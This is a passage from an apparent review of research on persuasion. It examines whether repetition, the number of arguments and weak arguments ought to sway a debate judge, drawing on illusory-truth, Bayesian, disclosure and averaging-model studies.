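In the first experiment, 75 people judged new and repeated statements after ten minutes and after a week. Repetition shortened the nondecision time, moved the starting point towards "true" and raised the drift rate. These effects were weaker after a week. To separate reading from deciding, the second experiment had 81 people read a question, which they might have seen before, and then judge a one-word answer to it. They read repeated questions faster and still leaned towards "true". Repetition no longer affected the drift rate when the model included only the time spent on the answer, but it did when the reading time was added. Stump and colleagues suggest that people may begin gathering evidence while they read the question.

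The illusory truth effect seems to be partly a readiness to say "true" and partly a sense that more evidence supports the statement. Stump and colleagues attribute the faster build-up of evidence to easier processing of the concepts, but stronger links in memory might also produce it. The diffusion model therefore doesn't settle the disagreement between the fluency and referential accounts.

### How much further repetition adds

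In most experiments, participants see a statement once and are then asked about it. Hassan and Barber tested the effect of many more showings. In the first session of each of their experiments, online participants rated how interesting they found a series of trivia statements, some of which appeared repeatedly. All the statements were true but obscure. A week later, the participants rated those statements and some new ones from 1 ("not truthful") to 6 ("very truthful"). The final samples were 51 people in the first experiment and 57 in the second.

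| Showings in the first session | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.76 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.49 | 4.49 | 4.69 | – | – |
| Second experiment | 3.64 | 4.26 | – | – | – | 4.78 | 4.72 | 4.87 |

The largest gain in rated truth came with the second exposure, when people rated a statement they had seen once in the first session. That one earlier showing produced about half of the total rise in each experiment. In the second experiment, the next eight showings added another half a point, and the 18 after that added less than a tenth of a point, which was not statistically significant.

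Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic because ratings followed the logarithm of the number of showings more closely than the number itself. But their average ratings level off faster than a logarithmic curve would. On a logarithmic curve, going from nine showings to 27 should add more than going from none to one, but it added only about a seventh as much. They say that a logarithmic curve in theory never stops rising, but acknowledge that their ratings seem to approach a ceiling after nine showings.

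Showing a claim eighteen times raised its rating by 1.08 points, while showing it once raised it by 0.62, so a debater would gain little by repeating a single point many times. If he has room for eighteen sentences, and the judge will come across his claims again when she deliberates, he would probably gain more by making eighteen different claims than by making one claim eighteen times, unless everything depends on that one claim.

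Repetition can also backfire when people notice it and suspect a motive. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The interview stated one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations. Repetition by itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect that he was trying to persuade them, which offset most of the gain. A judge already knows that a debater is trying to persuade her, so she may be quicker to see repetition as a tactic, or she may expect it and not hold it against him. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025), which presents four preregistered experiments, reports that repetition instead makes a source more credible. Perhaps repetition helps a source until people start to question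 the reason for it.

### Whether knowledge protects

Lisa Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that repetition made people more likely to accept statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. Early researchers had assumed that repetition would matter only when people didn't know the answer. Udry and Barber (2024) reviewed later work in *The illusory truth effect* and concluded that repetition increases belief even in implausible claims.

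Fazio and colleagues also compared two models of how people reach an answer. Both use three probabilities: *K*, that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge; *F*, that she answers "true" because the statement feels easy; and *G*, that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. In one model, people consult their knowledge first and rely on ease only if they find nothing. In the other, ease can settle the matter before they consult their knowledge. The chance of calling a false statement true is then

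knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]

ease first: *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*

A person who has an 80% chance of retrieving the right answer, and otherwise guesses "true" half the time, accepts a new false statement 10% of the time under either model. If repetition raises *F* from 0 to 0.2, that rate rises to 12% when knowledge comes first and 28% when ease comes first. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found that the ease-first model fit the data better.

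*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (Shechter and Klauer, 2025) argues that the comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first model because it assumed that people are as good at spotting false statements as at confirming true ones. To reject the false statement about the leopard, someone has to remember that the right answer is the cheetah and notice the mismatch, whereas the true statement matches what is already in memory. The original test also counted a falsehood as known even if only 60% of an earlier group had answered it correctly. When Shechter and Klauer let knowledge differ between true and false statements, the models did about equally well across seven older sets of data, including Fazio's, so those data could not show whether knowledge comes first.

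They then tested the models more stringently. In their first experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and falsehoods so implausible that almost anyone would reject them. The effect of repetition was *d* = 0.37 for the true statements, 0.25 for the plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for the implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted this pattern, but the ease-first model did not. In the second experiment, 126 students saw either a helpful hint or an irrelevant one before each statement. The helpful hints made the students much more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than the ease-first model, but this time neither fitted well.

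Schmidt and Heck published three experiments a month later that tend to favor the ease-first model instead. They told participants what share of the statements were true, about 30% for some and about 70% for others, to see how this changed their answers. The ease-first model fitted well in all three experiments and clearly did best in the third, which had the most participants and the largest payments for correct answers. The revised knowledge-first model did better in some analyses of the first two, and Schmidt and Heck say that it remains a serious competitor.

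In their third experiment, the effect of repetition also depended on how many of the statements people expected to be true. Among people who had heard that a quarter were true, repetition raised the acceptance of well-known falsehoods from 19% to 25%. Among those who had heard that three-quarters were true, it raised acceptance from 29% to 44%. This information should not have changed *F* if *F* measured only ease of processing, but under the ease-first model the estimate for repeated statements was 0.08 in the first group and 0.26 in the second. Schmidt and Heck therefore doubt that *F* measures only ease of processing. A judge who assumes that debaters mostly tell the truth may be more easily swayed by repetition than one who expects to hear falsehoods.

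Knowledge seems to give partial protection against repetition. The disagreement is mostly about people who have the relevant knowledge but might fail to use it. The bridge judge usually has no independent knowledge of the deck or the inspections, so under both models she is exposed to repetition.

### The quality of the evidence

Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, catalogued 181 studies from 93 articles and unpublished reports. They planned a meta-analysis but dropped it because too many papers left out basic figures. About half of the studies gave no usable measure of how much ratings varied. Only 18% of the articles had raw data that Henderson and colleagues could open, and 16% included a preregistered study. Ye and colleagues have since combined 182 studies, but the gaps in the older papers remain.

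Of the 129 studies that reported an overall test, 96% found the effect. Henderson and colleagues think this may be a sign of publication bias, since small studies should fairly often miss even a real effect. But the high rate is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because most of these experiments compare each person's ratings of old and new statements, which is a sensitive method. If the true *d* for that comparison is 0.5, a study needs fewer than 60 people to detect it 96% of the time, and the average laboratory study had 89. Unpublished studies also found the effect about as often as published ones. The estimated size of the effect may well be inflated, but it would be surprising if there were no effect.

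It is harder to say how far the results extend beyond the laboratory. Three-quarters of the studies used trivia, more than half tested students, and all the published ones came from 12 Western countries. Only 6% of the tests took place more than a month after first exposure. In 85% of the studies, people saw each statement just once before the test, and 82% of the studies repeated it word for word. Only 4% repeated the gist in different words, as a debater normally would.

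## The view that number and repetition are real evidence

A judge may be right to count arguments, since there is usually more to say for a true conclusion than for a false one. How much weight she should give to their number or repetition depends on how the arguments reached her.

### What ten arguments are worth

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule shows how a judge should use it:

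odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the bridge judge starts with even odds that the bridge is safe. She then hears an argument that she had a 60% chance of hearing if the bridge is safe and a 50% chance of hearing if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the odds rise to 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55%. On its own, this argument is hardly worth her time. But the likelihood ratios of independent arguments multiply, and for ten arguments of this kind

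1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2

Odds of 6.2 to 1 equal a probability of 86%, and twenty such arguments would raise her probability above 97%. A judge who dismissed each argument as too weak to matter would miss a strong case.

Arguments are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the bridge is safe, hearing one of them doesn't change how likely we are to hear the others. Restatements are not independent. A debater who has said that inspectors passed the bridge can always add that it got through its inspection, whether or not it is safe, so the second sentence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Ten restatements of one argument justify odds of only 1.2 to 1. If the judge mistakes them for ten independent arguments, she will be 86% sure when she should be 55% sure. Many real cases fall in between. If five of the ten arguments rest on one engineer's survey and the other five on a second engineer's, they may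 be worth little more than two independent arguments, which would justify being about 59% sure.

Even ten independent arguments can be weaker evidence than they seem, because the debater chose them. If he can find ten separate arguments for whichever answer he has to defend, the judge was certain to hear ten, so their number has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave her at even odds. This holds even if every argument is true and none restates another. It is a mistake to multiply the odds by 1.2 for each argument, because that ratio applies to arguments she happened to come across, and he selected these because they favoured his side. A particular argument may still move her if he would have struggled to make it about an unsafe bridge.

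Counting arguments is therefore rational when they are independent and their number depends on which answer is true. A council officer who lists every reason she can think of, on both sides, probably meets the second condition fairly well, but a professional advocate probably doesn't.

### What an interested party leaves out

Economists have studied selection of this kind in models of disclosure, in which someone with a stake in a decision can reveal or hide facts but cannot fake them. In the classic version, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981, a seller knows the quality of his goods, and buyers know that he does. A seller with the best goods will prove their quality. Buyers then take silence as a sign that the goods are not the best, which gives a seller with the second-best goods a reason to disclose too. The same reasoning applies at each lower level of quality,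 until only a seller with the worst goods has nothing to gain from disclosure. Buyers who are sceptical enough of silence therefore learn the quality of any seller's goods.

A judge can apply the same scepticism to a number of favourable facts. Suppose inspectors have examined the bridge independently over the years, and each inspection had a 60% chance of a good result if the bridge is safe and a 50% chance if it isn't. A good result has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and a bad one 0.8. The debater has all the records and shows the judge ten good results. If she started at even odds, her conclusion should depend on how many inspections there were and how many results he had room to show.

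| Inspections | Results he could show | Odds that the bridge is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All of them | 6.2 to 1 | 86% |
| 20 | All of them | 0.66 to 1 | 40% |
| 20 | Ten at most | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 40 | Ten at most | 1.0 to 1 | 50% |

If there were twenty inspections and he could have shown them all, the missing ten must have been bad, and the ten good results should make the judge slightly less confident that the bridge is safe. He would need twelve good results to make her more confident. If he had room for only ten, she could infer less from the missing results. He would have at least ten good ones 87% of the time with a safe bridge and 59% of the time with an unsafe one, so showing ten is modest evidence of safety. With forty inspections, he could almost always find ten good results, whether or not the bridge was safe.

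The judge usually won't know how many inspections there were. In later disclosure models that allow for this, a party with bad news can pass for one with no news, so some concealment succeeds. It is even harder to know how many arguments about a bridge are possible, because nobody keeps a record of them. The number a debater presents is still informative only to the extent that the false side has more trouble finding arguments. The models also assume that the debater can't invent good results. If he can, and nobody checks, ten good results may mean very little.

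### Cues and arguments as one kind of evidence

Psychologists have a separate reason to think that counting arguments can be a way of weighing evidence. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, propose that people process peripheral cues and arguments in the same way, by combining a piece of information with a rule they already believe. For example, an environmental specialist might say that freon destroys the ozone layer and that governments should therefore ban it. One listener agrees because he believes that governments should ban whatever destroys the ozone layer. Another agrees because she believes that experts are right. According to the ELM, the first listener is responding to an argument and the second to a cue, but both are reasoning from evidence to a conclusion. Someone who believes that well-supported conclusions tend to be true can reason in the same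 way from the number of arguments.

In this theory, evidence is whatever a person takes to be relevant. Someone who believes that badly dressed speakers are usually wrong would have evidence against a badly dressed debater. So Kruglanski and Thompson give us reason to think that counting arguments is a form of reasoning, but not that it is good reasoning. Whether it is good depends on whether the judge's rule is true of the debater she is judging.

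They explain the ELM's results by arguing that experimenters had made cues easier to take in than arguments. They judged the cue to be easier in all thirteen of the well-known studies they examined. The cue came before the arguments in nine studies and at the same time in the other four. One of the thirteen was Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 comparison of three arguments with nine. A student can see roughly how many arguments a page contains without reading it, but has to read them to judge their quality.

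If difficulty is what matters, a cue that takes work to understand should influence people who are thinking hard and have little effect on people who aren't. Kruglanski and Thompson tested this with students at the University of Maryland, who read a man's full-page CV and then a letter in which he gave six arguments for compulsory exams. The CV showed either that he was an expert on university curricula or that he worked on physical education for schoolchildren. Students who might have to take the exams rated them 0.22 on average, on a scale from −4 to 4, when the writer was an expert and −0.95 when he wasn't. His expertise made no reliable difference to students who would not have to take them. Petty and colleagues had found the opposite in 1981, using much shorter information about the speaker.

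Another experiment compared the full-page CV with a two-sentence summary. Some students had to keep a nine-digit number in mind while they read. Doing so removed the effect of expertise with the full CV but not with the summary.

Conversely, short arguments could act as cues. In the last experiment, 174 students read two one-sentence arguments for the exams and then six longer ones. Kruglanski and Thompson varied the strength of each set separately.

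| Involvement | Short arguments weak | Short arguments strong | Long arguments weak | Long arguments strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.93 | 2.20 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| High | 1.12 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 1.94 |

Uninvolved students responded to the strength of the short arguments but not the long ones, while involved students did the opposite. So uninvolved people seem to notice argument quality when doing so takes little effort, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they ignore it.

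Petty and Briñol, in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, restate the ELM in a way that answers much of this. They hold that any feature of the source, message, recipient or context can work through any of the main processes. A student who studies a long CV carefully is then thinking about the speaker's expertise through the central route, and the ELM can explain the result. The answer is fair, since Petty and Cacioppo had allowed for this in 1986, when they also wrote that some cues involve fairly complex reasoning. It also leaves the two sides less to disagree about, because both expect a busy judge to use whatever information is easiest to take in and a more careful judge to use more of the available information.

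Kruglanski and Thompson didn't vary how hard it was to tell the number of arguments. Their theory suggests that this difficulty would matter, because a judge can see the length of a list at a glance but has to read closely to find out how many different arguments it contains. A hurried judge would then respond to the length of the list, while a careful one would respond to the number of different arguments, which is much better evidence.

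### Repetition from a source that is usually right

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* (Orchinik, Rand and Bhui, 2024) similarly defends believing repeated claims, arguing that the illusory truth effect is a sensible adaptation to a world in which most of what people hear is true. In its formal model, believing repeated statements more is rational when the source is credible but sometimes makes errors. Repetition would be no evidence if the source had no tendency towards the truth, and it would add nothing if the source never erred, because hearing the claim once would settle the question.

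In a simplified version, a source makes many statements, choosing each one independently, and is α times as likely to choose any given true statement as any given false one. Hearing the same statement *n* times then has a likelihood ratio of αⁿ. If α is 1.5, a listener who starts out 50% confident that a statement is true should become 60% confident after one hearing, 69% after two and 77% after three. If α is 0.5, because the source favors falsehoods, confidence should fall to 33% after one hearing and 20% after two. A mostly truthful source may choose a false statement once by accident, but it is less likely to choose the same one repeatedly.

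Orchinik and colleagues point out that their model fits several known findings, including the smaller gains from later repetitions. The model also implies a larger effect for implausible statements, but Shechter and Klauer found their smallest effect for falsehoods that almost anyone would reject. Those falsehoods may be more extreme than the statements the model is meant to cover.

The model's most distinctive prediction is that repetition should help less, or even hurt, when the source is unreliable. To test it, Orchinik and colleagues showed 4,966 people sixteen news headlines over three rounds, asking each time whether they would like, comment on or share them. One group saw twelve true headlines and the other saw four. Both groups then saw six of the sixteen again, three true and three false, mixed with new ones, and rated their belief in each on a 100-point scale. Repetition had a significantly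 smaller effect in the group that had seen mostly false headlines. But the effects were small, between about 1 and 4 points depending on whether the analysis covered true headlines, false ones or both.

A second experiment, with 2,484 people, used statements from Joe Biden and Donald Trump and asked participants which of them they trusted to tell the truth on important issues. Whether a statement came from the trusted politician predicted the effect of repetition better than its familiarity, interest or plausibility did. Another paper with the main title *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reports an online experiment in which most people showed no illusory truth effect when most of the statements around them were false. Some of them lowered their belief in statements they had seen before, as a rational reader would if the repetition came from an unreliable source.

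Other results fit this view less well. Some earlier experiments found the effect even after people were told that the source was unreliable. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) report in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that the effect held whether people saw a little advertising or a lot. More advertising ought to make a rational reader more cautious, though perhaps not by much, since an advertisement can be one-sided without being false. In Schmidt and Heck's third experiment, repetition raised belief in well-known falsehoods even among people who had heard that most of the statements were false, which is hard to defend as an inference.

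People seem to give repetition less credit in an unreliable environment, but often still too much. They may have learned over the years that familiar claims tend to be true, and then adjust only partly to a new setting. They might apply what they learned through a feeling of ease, so the fluency account and the rational account could both be right.

The model is less helpful to a debater because it treats each repetition as a fresh choice, so that a source who had made a slip would probably not make the same one again. A debater who decides beforehand to say eighteen times that the bridge passed its inspection doesn't reconsider the claim each time, so if he was wrong the first time, he will be wrong every time.

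### One voice taken for several

Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, asked whether people notice when several statements come from one person. They told 177 students about a focus group of five New Jersey homeowners and showed them comments in favour of preserving open space. One group of students read one comment from a member named Jim, another read three similar comments from Jim, and a third read the same three comments, one each from Jim, Mark and John. The students then estimated how many of the state's homeowners supported the policy.

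The averages were 57% after one comment, 66% after three from Jim and 72% after three from different people. Hearing Jim repeat himself therefore produced about 59% of the increase from hearing three homeowners. Weaver and colleagues say that, across their studies, one person's repeated opinion was on average 90% as influential as three people's opinions. That figure compares the final estimates rather than the increases, so it overstates how confused the students were.

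The students' response may also have made some sense. They had read that the comments were selected at random from the discussion. If the other homeowners had strongly opposed the policy, three random comments might well have included an objection.

That defence applies less well to a second experiment, in which 305 students saw an email from a member of a fictitious Belgian political party who wanted a more moderate policy on reproductive rights. For half of them, two more copies of the message appeared further down the page, apparently because of the email software. Students estimated support within the party at 38% on average after one copy and 44% after three. The difference remained when Weaver and colleagues included only the 271 students who knew that there was one writer and that any copies were identical. Extra copies made by software have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so they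 are not evidence of wider support in the party.

Repetition was less misleading when students already knew something about the group. In another experiment, three versions of the same argument from one person raised students' estimate of support in the fictitious party from 43% to 63%, but made no reliable difference when the speaker was a Republican. Even with a familiar group, a short delay could make repetition misleading. Princeton students who read one fellow student's repeated calls for professional schools were not misled if they answered at once. If they first spent five minutes on an unrelated article, they estimated more support among other students than those who had read a single call (4.37 compared with 3.55 on a seven-point scale). A debate judge may likewise discount repetition during a speech but fail to do so when she deliberates.

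These results all concern estimates of what other people think. Weaver and colleagues note that Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty studied personal opinions in 1981 and found that three arguments from one student persuaded people no more than one argument did. So the bridge judge might overestimate how many engineers share a debater's view without adopting it herself, unless she takes their supposed agreement as evidence.

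*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) measured belief in the claim itself. In the first experiment, 240 people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Two groups read four articles that said it would and one that said it wouldn't. For one group, the four positive articles cited four different experts (a true consensus), and for the other, they all cited the same expert (a false consensus). A third group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, the true-consensus group was 15 points more confident than the third group that the economy would keep improving, and the false-consensus group was 13 points more confident.

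The pattern was the same among participants who correctly identified every expert they had read about and no others, so it wasn't simply a result of overlooking the sources. Another experiment replaced the news articles with student essays, and every positive essay contained the same six facts. The true consensus raised confidence by 12 points and the false consensus by 11, although the later essays added no new facts and the writers had no expertise.

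People don't necessarily think the two kinds of consensus are equally believable. When Yousif and colleagues asked beforehand which would be more believable, 50% chose the true consensus, 16% chose the false one and 33% said they were the same. Those who chose the true consensus were then 20 points more confident after reading a true consensus and 14 points more confident after reading a false one. The 6-point difference was not statistically significant, and Yousif and colleagues conclude that these people failed to act on their own view. But each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment would probably have missed anything smaller than a medium-sized effect. These people may have discounted the false consensus somewhat.

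There are also reasons not to discount it completely. Four journalists who could have cited anyone may have chosen the same expert because she was the best one, in which case their choice is some evidence of her expertise. Four economists who agree may also share a source, such as the same government statistics. Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes followed up this second possibility in 2022 and found that people put more trust in a true consensus when the experiment made it clear that the experts had used independent data.

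The clearest sign that people can take the independence of sources into account comes from the last experiment by Yousif and colleagues, which used articles about whether a bear had appeared at a high school. Four articles citing four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but four citing the same witness raised it by only 4, which was not a significant increase. Repeating what one student saw obviously doesn't add another witness. The bridge judge would probably notice if twenty claims about a crack all came from one passer-by, but she could more easily miss that twenty claims about metal fatigue all came from one consultant's report.

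## The view that weak arguments lower the value of a case

In several experiments, people found a strong case less convincing when it came with weaker arguments, so a debater who makes twenty claims when three would be enough may be hurting his own side. By Bayes' rule, every independent argument with a likelihood ratio above 1 should instead make the judge more confident, even if it looks weak beside the others.

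### Averaging instead of adding

In the 1960s, the psychologist Norman Anderson studied how people form an impression of a stranger from a few adjectives. Their impressions behaved more like an average of the adjectives' values than like a sum. Applied to arguments, his averaging model is

*J* = (*w*₀*s*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₀ + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *J* is the person's judgment, *s*₀ is her initial opinion, and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the values she gives to the arguments on the same scale. Each weight *w* is how much the corresponding opinion or argument counts.

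Suppose the bridge judge uses a scale from 0 to 10, starts at 5 and gives everything equal weight. Three arguments that she values at 8 bring her to

(5 + 8 + 8 + 8) / 4 = 7.25

If the debater adds three more that she values at 6, she ends up lower:

(5 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 7 ≈ 6.71

The three weaker arguments alone would have raised her opinion from 5 to 5.75. A new argument moves the judgment towards its own value, so it helps only if that value is higher than the judgment she would otherwise have reached. An argument with a value of 6 would raise a judgment of 5 but lower one of 7.25.

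The same model explains why more arguments of equal value help. One argument valued at 8 brings the judge to 6.5, three bring her to 7.25 and nine to 7.7, because each addition reduces the share of her initial opinion in the average. She never gets past 8, however many she hears. Nine arguments valued at 6 bring her only to 5.9, lower than the 6.5 she reaches after a single argument valued at 8. If she added the values instead of averaging them, enough arguments valued at 6 would move her further than any fixed number valued at 8.

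James Shanteau's 1975 experiment with beads is a clear case of people averaging evidence when they shouldn't. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next. Box A was 70% white and 30% red, and Box B was the reverse. The first two beads were white, which makes the probability of Box A 84%. The next two pairs each had one white bead and one red. A white bead and a red bead cancel out, so the probability stayed at 84%. But people's average estimate fell from 69% after two beads to 64% after four and 61% after six. They seem to have treated each mixed pair as evidence for a probability of about 50% and moved their estimates towards it.

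### Arguments that provoke objections

Results from the 1984 message with three strong and three weak arguments had suggested that weak arguments might make a speaker less persuasive to involved readers. Friedrich and colleagues (1996), in *Argument Integration and Attitude-Change*, tested this more fully. They used the familiar case for final-year exams and separately varied involvement, the number of strong arguments and the number of weak ones. Both the ELM and Chaiken's theory implied that weak arguments could suppress the effect of strong ones among highly involved readers, but the few earlier tests had given conflicting results. Friedrich and colleagues clearly found the predicted suppression. The thoughts readers listed suggested that they combined favourable reactions to some arguments with unfavourable reactions to others.

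Adding and averaging could explain equally well why weak arguments make a case less persuasive. If a weak argument mainly provokes objections, its value is negative, so adding it lowers the total. Friedrich and Smith (1998), in *Suppressive Influence of Weak Arguments in Mixed-Quality Messages*, found some support for this. They tested whether weak arguments make strong ones look worse or simply do damage of their own. If they made strong ones look worse, it should matter which kind people read first, but the order affected neither people's attitudes nor their ratings of the arguments. A message with only weak arguments also led people to reject positions they had held before.

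To tell the two models apart, researchers need arguments that raise agreement when they appear alone but lower it when they accompany better ones. The weak arguments in the exam studies are often too bad for this. One argument says that requiring exams for graduate students but not undergraduates is like racial discrimination. A reader might reasonably decide that whoever made this argument is unreliable, and doubt their other arguments too.

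### Irrelevant details

Dilution can also happen when the extra information is irrelevant. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) reported that people made less extreme predictions about someone when they received irrelevant details along with useful information. In *"Top 10" reasons*, Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) give the example of a student who studies 30 hours a week. Dilution would mean that people expect him to do less well academically if they also know his favourite colour.

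In the averaging model, an irrelevant detail has a value near the middle of the scale and a weight above zero, so it pulls the judgment towards the middle. Useless details should therefore make a good student seem less promising and a poor one less hopeless. Similarly, a debater who adds them to an argument that the bridge is dangerous should make the bridge seem less dangerous.

People might have better reasons for responding this way. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to the everyday expectation that what people say is relevant. Someone who hears about a favourite colour may therefore assume that it matters. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, suggest that the details in the 1981 study made the person seem less typical of the group on which people based their predictions. Details that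 fit a hard-working student could instead strengthen the prediction.

The basic effect may also be less reliable than its fame suggests. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* reports a preregistered test in which 796 people predicted students' grade averages from information that pointed to either high or low grades. Some also read irrelevant details, such as that the student called himself cheerful, but the expected dilution did not appear. Peters and Rothbart's account, in which the effect depends on which details the experimenter picks, allows for such failures. It also means we can't assume an irrelevant claim will weaken a debater's case.

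### What speakers expect to work

Speakers may keep adding weak arguments because they don't expect them to weaken the case. In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) found across seven studies that people who present something tend to add up the values of its parts, while people who evaluate it tend to average them. In one example, presenters expected a $1,750 scholarship to seem more generous with an extra $15 for books, but recipients thought the package was less generous than the $1,750 alone.

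Weaver, Hock and Garcia tested whether this also happens with arguments. They suspected it might not, because a product is a single thing, while a list contains separate reasons. A mediocre restaurant may be a sign of how good the rest of a hotel is, but whether smoking makes your car smell has no bearing on whether it causes lung cancer. They compared real "top 10" lists with shorter versions that kept only the strongest reasons.

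In a study of 34 smokers, those who read the two strongest reasons to quit from a US government health agency's list rated their inclination to quit at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 3.90 for those who read all ten. Among 107 students, the three best reasons to vote produced stronger voting intentions than the full ten (6.25 against 5.54). Another study used ten reasons to attend the University of Michigan, from its lack of any academic weakness down to its many coffee houses. When 51 Michigan students chose between an advertisement with only the best reason and one with all ten, 83% chose the one with all ten. But readers found the single reason slightly more convincing (4.48 against 4.01).

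The students who chose the longer list had seen both versions, while each reader saw only one. The two groups might therefore have judged differently because the students could compare the lists, rather than because they were presenters. A debate judge, like the readers, sees only one version of a debater's case. She can compare it with his opponent's case, but not with the shorter one he could have made.

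The drop among smokers is also too large for the averaging model to explain easily. People rated the two strong reasons at 6.61 for seriousness and the other eight at 5.79. Smokers who saw only the strong reasons rated the overall severity of smoking's consequences at 6.39. If those who saw all ten reasons had averaged them, their rating should have been between 5.79 and 6.39, but it was 4.80. The individual ratings seem to have come from a wider group than the 34 smokers, who may have taken the weaker reasons less seriously. With so few people, the size of the drop could also be partly due to chance.

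### A poor reason as a sign that there is no better one

A weak argument can lower belief in its conclusion even when it is the only argument given. *Perceiving Speaker's Certainty* describes the original finding of this weak evidence effect. People who received weak evidence that a public policy would succeed thought success less likely than people who received no evidence, even though the evidence seemed supportive when people assessed it separately.

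Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, argue that lowering one's opinion of a case after hearing a weak argument can be a sensible inference about the speaker. If a prosecutor who badly wants a conviction calls one witness with circumstantial evidence, he probably has nothing better. In their model, the listener considers how likely the speaker would be to choose this evidence if his side were right and if it were wrong. The parameter β is how strongly she expects him to favour his own side. When β is zero, she assumes he picks from the true evidence at random, so she can take it at face value. As β grows, she becomes surer that he has presented his strongest evidence.

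They tested this with a game in which five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is over 5 inches, and the other wins if she decides it is under. Each contestant can see all five sticks and may show the judge one.

Suppose the first contestant shows a 6-inch stick, and all lengths are equally likely beforehand. If he picked it at random, the other four should average 5 inches, so the expected average of all five is 5.2 and the stick helps him slightly. If he picked his longest, the other four must lie between 1 and 6 inches and should average 3.5. The expected average of all five is then 4 inches, so the stick hurts his case even though it is longer than the midpoint. On these assumptions, his longest stick must be longer than about 7.7 inches to help him.

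In the experiment, 723 people first predicted which of five sticks a contestant would show, and then acted as the judge. Two-thirds expected him to show the stick that most favoured his side. When these people saw a stick only an inch on his side of the midpoint, their average belief in his side was 34.7 on a 100-point scale, where 50 is neutral. Among the other participants, the average was 50.1, so the weak evidence neither helped nor hurt.

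Barnett and colleagues measured these expectations instead of assigning them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as motivation. Their model also performed only slightly better than competing models. In one of those, evidence counts against a speaker whenever it falls below some minimum standard, whatever the listener thinks of the speaker's motives. But people's predictions about the contestant were related to their later judgments, which that model does not explain.

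Weak evidence can mislead in this way even when no speaker is picking his best item. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) models researchers who test a hypothesis with weak and strong experiments, and whose only bias is in which results they report. In this model, a purely rational reader can sometimes become less confident in the hypothesis after seeing weak evidence for it.

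This explanation fits a weak argument offered alone better than one that follows strong arguments. If a contestant allowed to show two sticks showed a 9-inch one and a 6-inch one, he would reveal that his second-best stick was mediocre. But if he showed only the 9-inch stick, a sceptical judge would assume that his second was shorter than 6 inches. Showing the 6-inch stick should therefore hurt him only if the judge wouldn't otherwise have wondered about a second stick. Similarly, a debater who stops after three excellent arguments may leave the judge with the impression that he has more like them, and a poor fourth argument would undo that impression.

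### How weak is too weak

In the averaging model, the effect of an extra argument depends on how its strength compares with the judgment the case would produce without it. In four experiments reported in *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024), some participants read one strong argument for a project, and others read the same argument after three or four weaker ones. Everyone then rated the project from 1 to 5. Participants in the first two experiments also rated the strength of the weaker arguments out of 5, while the strength ratings for the other two experiments came from pretests.

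| Topic | Average strength of the extra arguments | Attitude after the strong argument alone | Attitude with the extra arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural centre | 3.21 | 3.88 | 4.22 |
| Railway line | 2.82 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| Swimming pool | 2.27 | 4.32 | 4.04 |
| Health check, weak extras | 1.58 | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| Health check, moderate extras | 3.35 | 3.56 | 4.07 |

Extra arguments helped when people rated them above the middle of the scale and hurt when people rated them below it. The health check is the best comparison because the topic and the strong argument stayed the same. Adding dietary tips or savings for the health system made the check more attractive, while adding a free video or a break from the daily routine made it less attractive.

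The three harmful effects were fairly small, with a *d* between about 0.3 and 0.5, and the evidence for each is weak. Obermaier and Koch used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance. An ordinary two-tailed test comparing the two railway averages would give a *p*-value of about .08. The weak arguments always came first, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a debater would do as much harm by ending with them.

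These results also don't establish that people were averaging. A third group in the railway study read only the weak arguments and rated the project 2.70 on average. An adding model fits all three groups' averages if people start at 2.98, the strong argument adds 0.77 and the weak ones subtract 0.28. A model with three free numbers can fit any three averages, but a starting point almost exactly in the middle of the scale is quite believable. Obermaier and Koch did not include a group that read no arguments, which could have shown whether the weak ones were mildly helpful or harmful by themselves.

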